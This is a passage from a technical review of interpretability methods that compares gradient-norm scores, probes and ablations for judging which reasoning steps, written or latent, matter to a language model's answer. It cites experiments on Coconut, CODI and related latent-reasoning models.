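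The most striking result came from one sorting model, where removing two hidden heroes lowered accuracy from 65% to 33% and removing two gradient bloats raised it to 68.5%. This model, the one with the negative correlation, was the most extreme of the ten. The drop is also expected, because hidden heroes are defined partly by how much accuracy falls without them. In a reversing model, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 0.5% when two hidden heroes were removed and to 8.5% when two gradient bloats were removed, so components with inflated gradients still mattered a lot there.

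Ye describes the effect of removing gradient bloats as a coin flip. On lists of the lengths used in training, removing them from nine sorting models lowered accuracy by 39 points in one model, while the changes in the other eight ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. These results suggest a risk of rare large failures more than an even chance of help or harm. In the revised paper, removing such components together was quite harmful.

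Little of this carries over directly to reasoning steps, because Ye's gradients are taken with respect to weights, not the text's vectors. Ye also averaged over many lists, whereas a step score describes a single chain, and the networks were tiny and wrote no reasoning. The results are still a reason for caution, because the same score, computed in the same way on the same architecture, agreed well with ablation on one task and poorly on another. Validating a step score on school arithmetic would not be enough to justify using it on competition problems or code.

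### Reading importance from activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Once trained, it can score a step without a backward pass and before the model has written later steps, so it is a low-compute alternative to gradients.

Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to separate steps that the gradient version had dropped in its initial selection from steps that stayed in the core, leaving out the steps in between. The probes averaged a step's activations over its tokens and combined all layers. They were right 80 to 84% of the time on sets with equal numbers of each kind of step, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time when given the whole prefix.

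Since gradients helped produce the labels, the probes might have learned to predict gradients instead of removability. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random-order search. Accuracy was about the same as before on HARP (80 to 83%) and 2 to 6 points lower on MATH-500 (75 to 80%). Probes trained on labels assigned at random stayed at 50%. Most of what the probes detect therefore doesn't depend on the gradient ranking. The control supports the probes but doesn't validate gradient norms, because labels from a search without gradients were almost as predictable.

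Another concern is that the probes may recognise the problem as well as the step. Nikankin and colleagues describe dividing the labelled steps, not the problems, into training and evaluation sets. If steps from one chain appear in both sets, a probe can gain accuracy by learning that most steps in that chain are removable. This could also explain part of the benefit of context. On HARP, a probe for the 7-billion-parameter model was right 82.5% of the time when the model had read the whole chain up to the step, and 57.3% when it had read the step alone. Evaluating the probes on unseen problems would show whether they rely on recognising the problem. Nikankin and colleagues also report each probe's best accuracy over 30 rounds of training, which slightly inflates the figures.

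Simple features of the text do not fully explain the probes' success. Nikankin and colleagues fitted one regression on a step's position, length, count of numbers, similarity to earlier steps and use of several kinds of phrase. It predicted better than chance but much worse than the probes. Probes also worked on activations from a different model reading the same chain, so what they detect is not specific to the model that wrote the chain.

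*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, applies the same idea to resampling. It reports that small probes reliably identify the sentences that resampling marks as important, using many orders of magnitude less compute. The paper presents this as evidence that resampling importance reflects a real property of the model's computation rather than an artefact of the measurement. This inference is less well supported than the practical result, because resampling tends to mark sentences that plan or backtrack as important. A probe could therefore do well by detecting those kinds of sentence, whatever role they play in the computation.

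Probes need labelled training data. Labelling 100 chains of 144 sentences by resampling takes about 1.4 million continuations, after which the probe needs only one forward pass for each new chain. Because gradients need no labels, they remain attractive for a new model or an unfamiliar kind of problem. But anyone who can produce the labels could also use them to test whether the probe or the gradient score predicts effects better.

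### The comparison that is still missing

Nikankin and colleagues have released their chains and the results of their importance analysis, which provide much of the material for a direct test. One backward pass per chain, with the answer's log-odds as the target, would give every step a gradient-norm score. A researcher could then check how often steps in the core score higher than removed steps from the same chain. The labels for core and removed steps should come from the random-order search, because it didn't use gradients.

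Labels from one random order depend partly on which of several routes happened to survive. Running the search several times and recording how often each step stays in the core would reduce this dependence and give each step a graded value instead of a yes or no. Step length and position would serve as baselines, and a probe tested on unseen problems would be the main competitor. Deleting each step on its own and recording the change in the answer's log-probability would add a second reference on the same chains.

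## Latent reasoning, where the gradient passes through every step

In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps are vectors that the model feeds back into itself, so no sampled token interrupts the gradient between steps. The gradient from the answer therefore includes an early step's effect on the content of later steps, which it misses in a written chain. Researchers can also overwrite one step and let the model recompute everything after it. This makes latent reasoning a good test of whether gradient scores mislead only because sampled tokens interrupt the gradient.

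### Coconut and CODI

Most of the experiments use two designs, Coconut and CODI. Both read the question, take the last layer's hidden state at the final position, and use it as the input at the next position in place of a token embedding. They repeat this a fixed number of times, six in the main experiments, and then write the answer as ordinary text. Coconut feeds the hidden state back unchanged, while CODI first passes it through a small learned transformation.

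Coconut and CODI are also trained differently. Coconut's training starts with written chains of reasoning and replaces their segments with latent steps in stages. CODI learns to give the right answer while matching some of its hidden states to those of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. On the pens question, either model would produce six vectors and then "10", without writing any reasoning about boxes. Each step is a single vector, so the scores need no correction for step length.

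### The gradient at one step

Let z_t be the vector for step t. The model computes it from the question and all the earlier vectors, and it computes the answer's loss L from the question and all T vectors. The gradient at step t is then

dL/dz_t = ∂L/∂z_t + Σ J_stᵀ · dL/dz_s, summed over the later steps s

The first term is the direct path, in which the answer's positions read step t through attention. J_st is a Jacobian, a matrix containing the slope of every component of z_s with respect to every component of z_t when the other steps stay fixed. For the first of three steps, the formula expands to

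dL/dz_1 = ∂L/∂z_1 + J_21ᵀ · ∂L/∂z_2 + J_31ᵀ · ∂L/∂z_3 + J_21ᵀ · J_32ᵀ · ∂L/∂z_3

The last term passes through every step in turn. In a chain of T steps, the corresponding term for step t is a product of T − t Jacobians. The other terms skip steps, because attention connects each step directly to all the earlier ones.

The gradient passes through every step only if the software keeps the connections between steps. If it generates the vectors first, saves them and then reads them back as fixed inputs, only the direct term ∂L/∂z_t remains. The score then leaves out a step's effect through later steps, as it does on a written chain.

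### Position can decide the score

Long products of Jacobians tend to shrink or grow. Suppose there are six steps, each a single number that influences only the next one, with a gain of 0.5 per transition, and the answer is computed from the last step alone. The gradient at the first step is then 0.5⁵ = 1/32 of the gradient at the last, regardless of what the first step contributed.

If the first step is 32, the later ones are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the margin equals the last step. Setting any of the six steps to zero then lowers the margin by 1, because every later step also becomes zero. All six have the same causal effect, but the last gets 51% of the gradient-norm total and the first gets 1.6%. Gradient times input gives every step a score of 1, which is correct here because the example is linear.

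Direct paths can reverse the pattern. If the answer also reads every step with a slope of 1, the first step has the highest score:

| Gradient at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer reads only the last step | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The answer reads every step | 1.97 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Both rows are accurate as sensitivities, but a steady rise or fall shouldn't be read as a ranking of what the steps contributed. One remedy is to divide each norm by the average norm at the same position over many questions, which is easy when every chain has six steps. This can identify questions where the answer is unusually sensitive to step 3, but it can't establish that step 3 generally matters more than step 1.

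### Sensitivity to the latent vectors as a whole

The makers of CALR, Wei and colleagues, average the ratio of latent to question gradient norms over many questions:

ratio = (1/n) Σ ‖∇_z L‖ / ‖∇_x L‖, averaged over n questions

Here z stands for the latent vectors and x for the question's input embeddings. The three systems compared all learn latent steps from images of written derivations. RoT produces continuous vectors, while DLR-SFT picks its steps from a finite set of codes. CALR also produces continuous vectors, and its training requires a separate reader to recover the answer from them without seeing the question.

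Wei and colleagues also intervened on the latent vectors, using 300 school mathematics problems:

| System | Gradient ratio | Accuracy with its own latents | With another problem's latents | With latents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 1.12 | 43% | 42% | 1% |
| CALR | 0.26 | 64% | 1% | Under 2% |
| DLR-SFT | 0.13 | 53% | 53% | 51% |

The ratio is accurate for DLR-SFT, whose answers hardly need the latent steps, but it overstates how much RoT's answers depend on reasoning in those steps. RoT needs some latent vectors, but vectors from a different problem work almost as well, and so does one fixed set used for every problem. The vectors act as a signal to answer rather than a record of reasoning about the problem. The gradient can be large in such a system because some change to the vectors would affect the answer, even if replacing one problem's vectors with another's would not.

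For CALR, the gradient ratio wrongly suggests that the answer depends mainly on the question. The latent gradient is only about a quarter as large as the question's, but replacing the latent vectors lowers accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, while hiding the question from the part of the model that answers lowers it by just 2.4. The mismatch arises partly because each gradient holds the other input fixed, so the question's gradient leaves out everything the question contributes through the latent vectors.

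Correcting for the number of latent vectors (32 in RoT and CALR, about six in DLR-SFT) raises DLR-SFT's ratio from 0.13 to about 0.30 on CALR's scale. DLR-SFT, which ignores its latent steps, then scores slightly higher than CALR, which relies on them almost completely. In these three systems, the share of the answer's attention that goes to the latent vectors (69% for CALR, 39% for RoT and 6% for DLR-SFT) is a better guide to how much the answer depends on them, though three systems are too few to recommend this measure in general.

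### Which tokens respond to latent vectors

*GradCuit* instead inserts a few adjustable latent vectors at a middle layer, between the prompt and the generated text, and changes them to raise a reward.

Its gradients were largest for connectors, which means the latent vectors could influence those tokens most. This is no evidence that the connectors helped to produce the answer, because the gradients don't measure how much each step could influence the answer, as a step score does.

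The paper's ablations are better evidence that the method improves accuracy than that the vectors mainly affect how the model connects its reasoning. Accuracy averaged 60.5% without the inserted prefix, 62.0% with a fixed prefix, and 66.6% with reward-guided updates. Random updates beat the fixed prefix in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Changing the vectors clearly affects accuracy, but the effect could come through connectors, numbers or the model's choice of method. A more direct test would be to shift the vectors, regenerate the text, and compare how often connectors change with how often other equally uncertain tokens do.

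### Overwriting one step

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one latent step with zeros, let the model recompute the later steps, and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3 4B.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, several models changed 10 to 20% of their answers, or more. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge, the figure was mostly below 10%. Coconut generally changed more answers than CODI with the same underlying model, and stronger underlying models changed fewer. These figures include wrong answers that became right, so they measure how much the answers depend on a step rather than how much the step helps.

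The effect varied by step and in several cases peaked in the middle of the chain. A score that only rises or falls with position cannot show such a peak. Zeros are an unnatural input, but in the one model Li and colleagues used for this check, five other replacements, including average vectors and added noise, gave a similar pattern across steps. Weaker replacements changed fewer answers.

A step can also matter after the answer has become available. When Li and colleagues stopped the models early and made them answer, the models solved most of the CommonsenseQA questions they ever solved within the first few steps. On GSM8K, the number of solved questions often kept growing up to step six. This number includes every question a model answered correctly at that stop or an earlier one, so it can't fall, and part of the growth may come from repeated chances to be right.

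They measured influence between steps by zeroing step t, making the model answer at a later step s, and recording how far its predictions for the correct answer's tokens shifted. They did the same for models that write out their reasoning, overwriting the hidden state at the end of each written segment. In the written chains, at least 60% of the total influence ran between neighbouring steps, compared with 33% if it were spread evenly over the 15 pairs of steps. In the latent chains, much more of the influence skipped steps, and in Coconut it often ran from an early step straight to the last one. The comparison is imperfect because a written segment has many positions and the experiment changed only one. Still, the skipping suggests that a simple chain of Jacobians describes the latent models poorly and that the direct paths matter.

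An experiment by Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, supports the same conclusion. They ran a model on two questions, copied a latent step's internal state from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second output moved towards the first. In a GPT-2 version of Coconut on GSM8K, copying any one of the first three steps closed about 40% of the gap between the outputs, while copying the last step closed 7%. Copying all six closed 69%, much less than the sum of the separate effects, because copying an early step also restores the later steps that the model computes from it. Under the 1/32 pattern, a gradient norm would rank these steps in roughly the opposite order.

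### Removing what the gradient points to

Aswal and colleagues also tested gradients directly. For each latent position, they collected the gradients of the loss on the correct answer over many questions and found the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. They then split each latent vector into the part along these directions and the rest, and multiplied the first part by 0 to remove it or by a number above 1 to amplify it. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

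They trained GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters separately on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic task in which the model follows links in a graph. Besides Coconut and CODI, they included two controls. One has learned but fixed thought tokens instead of feedback, and the other is a Coconut model that saw its training stages in a partly mixed order. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Task and model | Intact | All latent steps removed | Gradient directions removed | Random directions removed |
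|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K, CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| GSM8K, mixed-order Coconut | 30.8 | 39.1 | 9.9 | 28.9 |
| GSM8K, fixed tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 26.4 |
| ProsQA, Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| ProsQA, CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| ProsQA, mixed-order Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| ProsQA, fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

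The first row is the best evidence for gradients in this setting. Removing the gradient directions did almost as much damage as removing every latent step, while removing random directions did almost none. The size of the change doesn't explain the difference, because the gradient directions held about 37% of the vectors' length and the same number of random directions would hold about 41%.

The mixed-order model on GSM8K shows why the damage from an ablation is a poor measure of usefulness. It did better with no latent steps, yet removing the gradient directions cut its accuracy by two thirds. Its answers were highly sensitive to steps that lowered its accuracy. A high gradient norm on such a step would correctly measure that sensitivity, but it would be misleading as evidence that the step helped.

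The mixed-order model on ProsQA is the case that gradients failed to explain. Removing all its latent steps lowered its score by 4.2 points, more than chance would explain, but removing only the gradient directions did not lower it at all. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the steps' influence is spread out rather than concentrated in a few directions. However, the gradient directions accounted for only 4.5% of the vectors' length, so removing them changed the vectors very little. Removing the steps also removes the positions where the model computes, which might matter more than losing the vectors' content.

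### Amplifying instead of removing

The next table gives the percentage of answers that changed when Aswal and colleagues multiplied each part by 2, 10 or 100. The first number in each pair is for gradient directions and the second is for random ones.

| Task and model | × 2 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Coconut | 26 / 20 | 66 / 80 | 86 / 85 |
| GSM8K, CODI | 25 / 11 | 38 / 58 | 40 / 94 |
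| GSM8K, mixed-order Coconut | 31 / 29 | 69 / 94 | 93 / 100 |
| GSM8K, fixed tokens | 16 / 4 | 53 / 28 | 57 / 48 |
| ProsQA, Coconut | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 34 / 1 |
| ProsQA, CODI | 0.6 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
| ProsQA, mixed-order Coconut | 0.2 / 0 | 44 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ProsQA, fixed tokens | 0.2 / 0 | 2 / 0.2 | 49 / 1 |

The table shows large gaps between the two rates on GSM8K, although Aswal and colleagues call them comparable. Doubling the gradient part changed more answers than doubling the random part in all four GSM8K models. At a factor of 10, the random part had the larger effect in three of the four. A local measure should behave this way, because the gradient gives the directions in which small changes matter most, while a large change in almost any direction can push the vectors into regions not covered in training.

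For Coconut on ProsQA, removing the latent steps made no difference, but amplifying the gradient directions a hundredfold changed a third of the answers. Amplifying random directions changed 1%, even though by a rough calculation this moved the vectors nearly five times as far. The gradient can therefore be used to find directions that could change the answer, even though the model doesn't need its latent steps to reach that answer.

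In the mixed-order model, by contrast, multiplying the random directions by 10 changed far more answers than doing the same to the gradient directions. But the random directions held about 14% of each vector's length, against 4.5% for the gradient directions, so the same factor moved the vectors about three times as far. Most of the difference disappears when the changes are of similar size. Multiplying the gradient part by 10 shifted the vectors by about 40% of their length and changed 44% of the answers, while multiplying the random part by 5 shifted them by about 57% and changed 40%. The amplification results are therefore weak evidence that gradients missed the directions that influence this model's answers, and the removal result is better evidence.

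These results don't rank the six steps, because the directions come from gradients pooled over many questions and the experiment changes the latent positions together. They support using a gradient's direction to find sensitive parts of a vector, but they don't test whether the step with the largest gradient norm has the largest effect.

### What carries over to written chains

To test a step in a written chain, an experimenter has to either delete it while keeping the later text fixed or sample many new continuations. With latent reasoning, a single overwrite of a step also changes everything that follows from it, usually without randomness. The gradient covers the same paths, so if the two methods disagree, the cause must be something other than the gradient's break at sampled tokens, which is hard to separate from other causes in written reasoning.

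Gradient scores can disagree with what drives the answer even when the gradient passes through every step. RoT is sensitive to vectors whose content it doesn't use, and on ProsQA, Coconut is sensitive to steps it could do without. A way to pass gradients through sampled tokens would therefore fix only one defect of the scores for written chains.

The size of these effects varies even among small models. When Aswal and colleagues repeated their work with a Llama model of about 1.2 billion parameters, removing the latent steps no longer hurt the mixed-order model on ProsQA, and on GSM8K it lowered that model's score by 2 points instead of raising it. The one clear failure of gradient directions therefore comes from a single GPT-2 model. Each model also learned only one task and had only six latent steps.

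Coconut and CODI may not represent larger systems well either. With GPT-2, CODI and written reasoning both scored about 42% on GSM8K. When Wei and colleagues trained both methods on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, Coconut scored 16% and CODI 7%, compared with 26% for answering directly and 81% for written reasoning. An explanation of how GPT-2's answers depend on latent steps may not hold for a model in which latent steps lower accuracy.

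These experiments can show that sensitivity and causal effect sometimes differ, since a few clear cases are enough, but not how often they differ in large models that reason in text. For a chain of six latent steps, there is little reason to rely on the gradient alone, because overwriting each step in turn takes only six more runs. Aswal and colleagues have released their models, including intermediate training checkpoints, so researchers could compute the gradient norm at each step and compare it with the share of answers that change when they overwrite that step.
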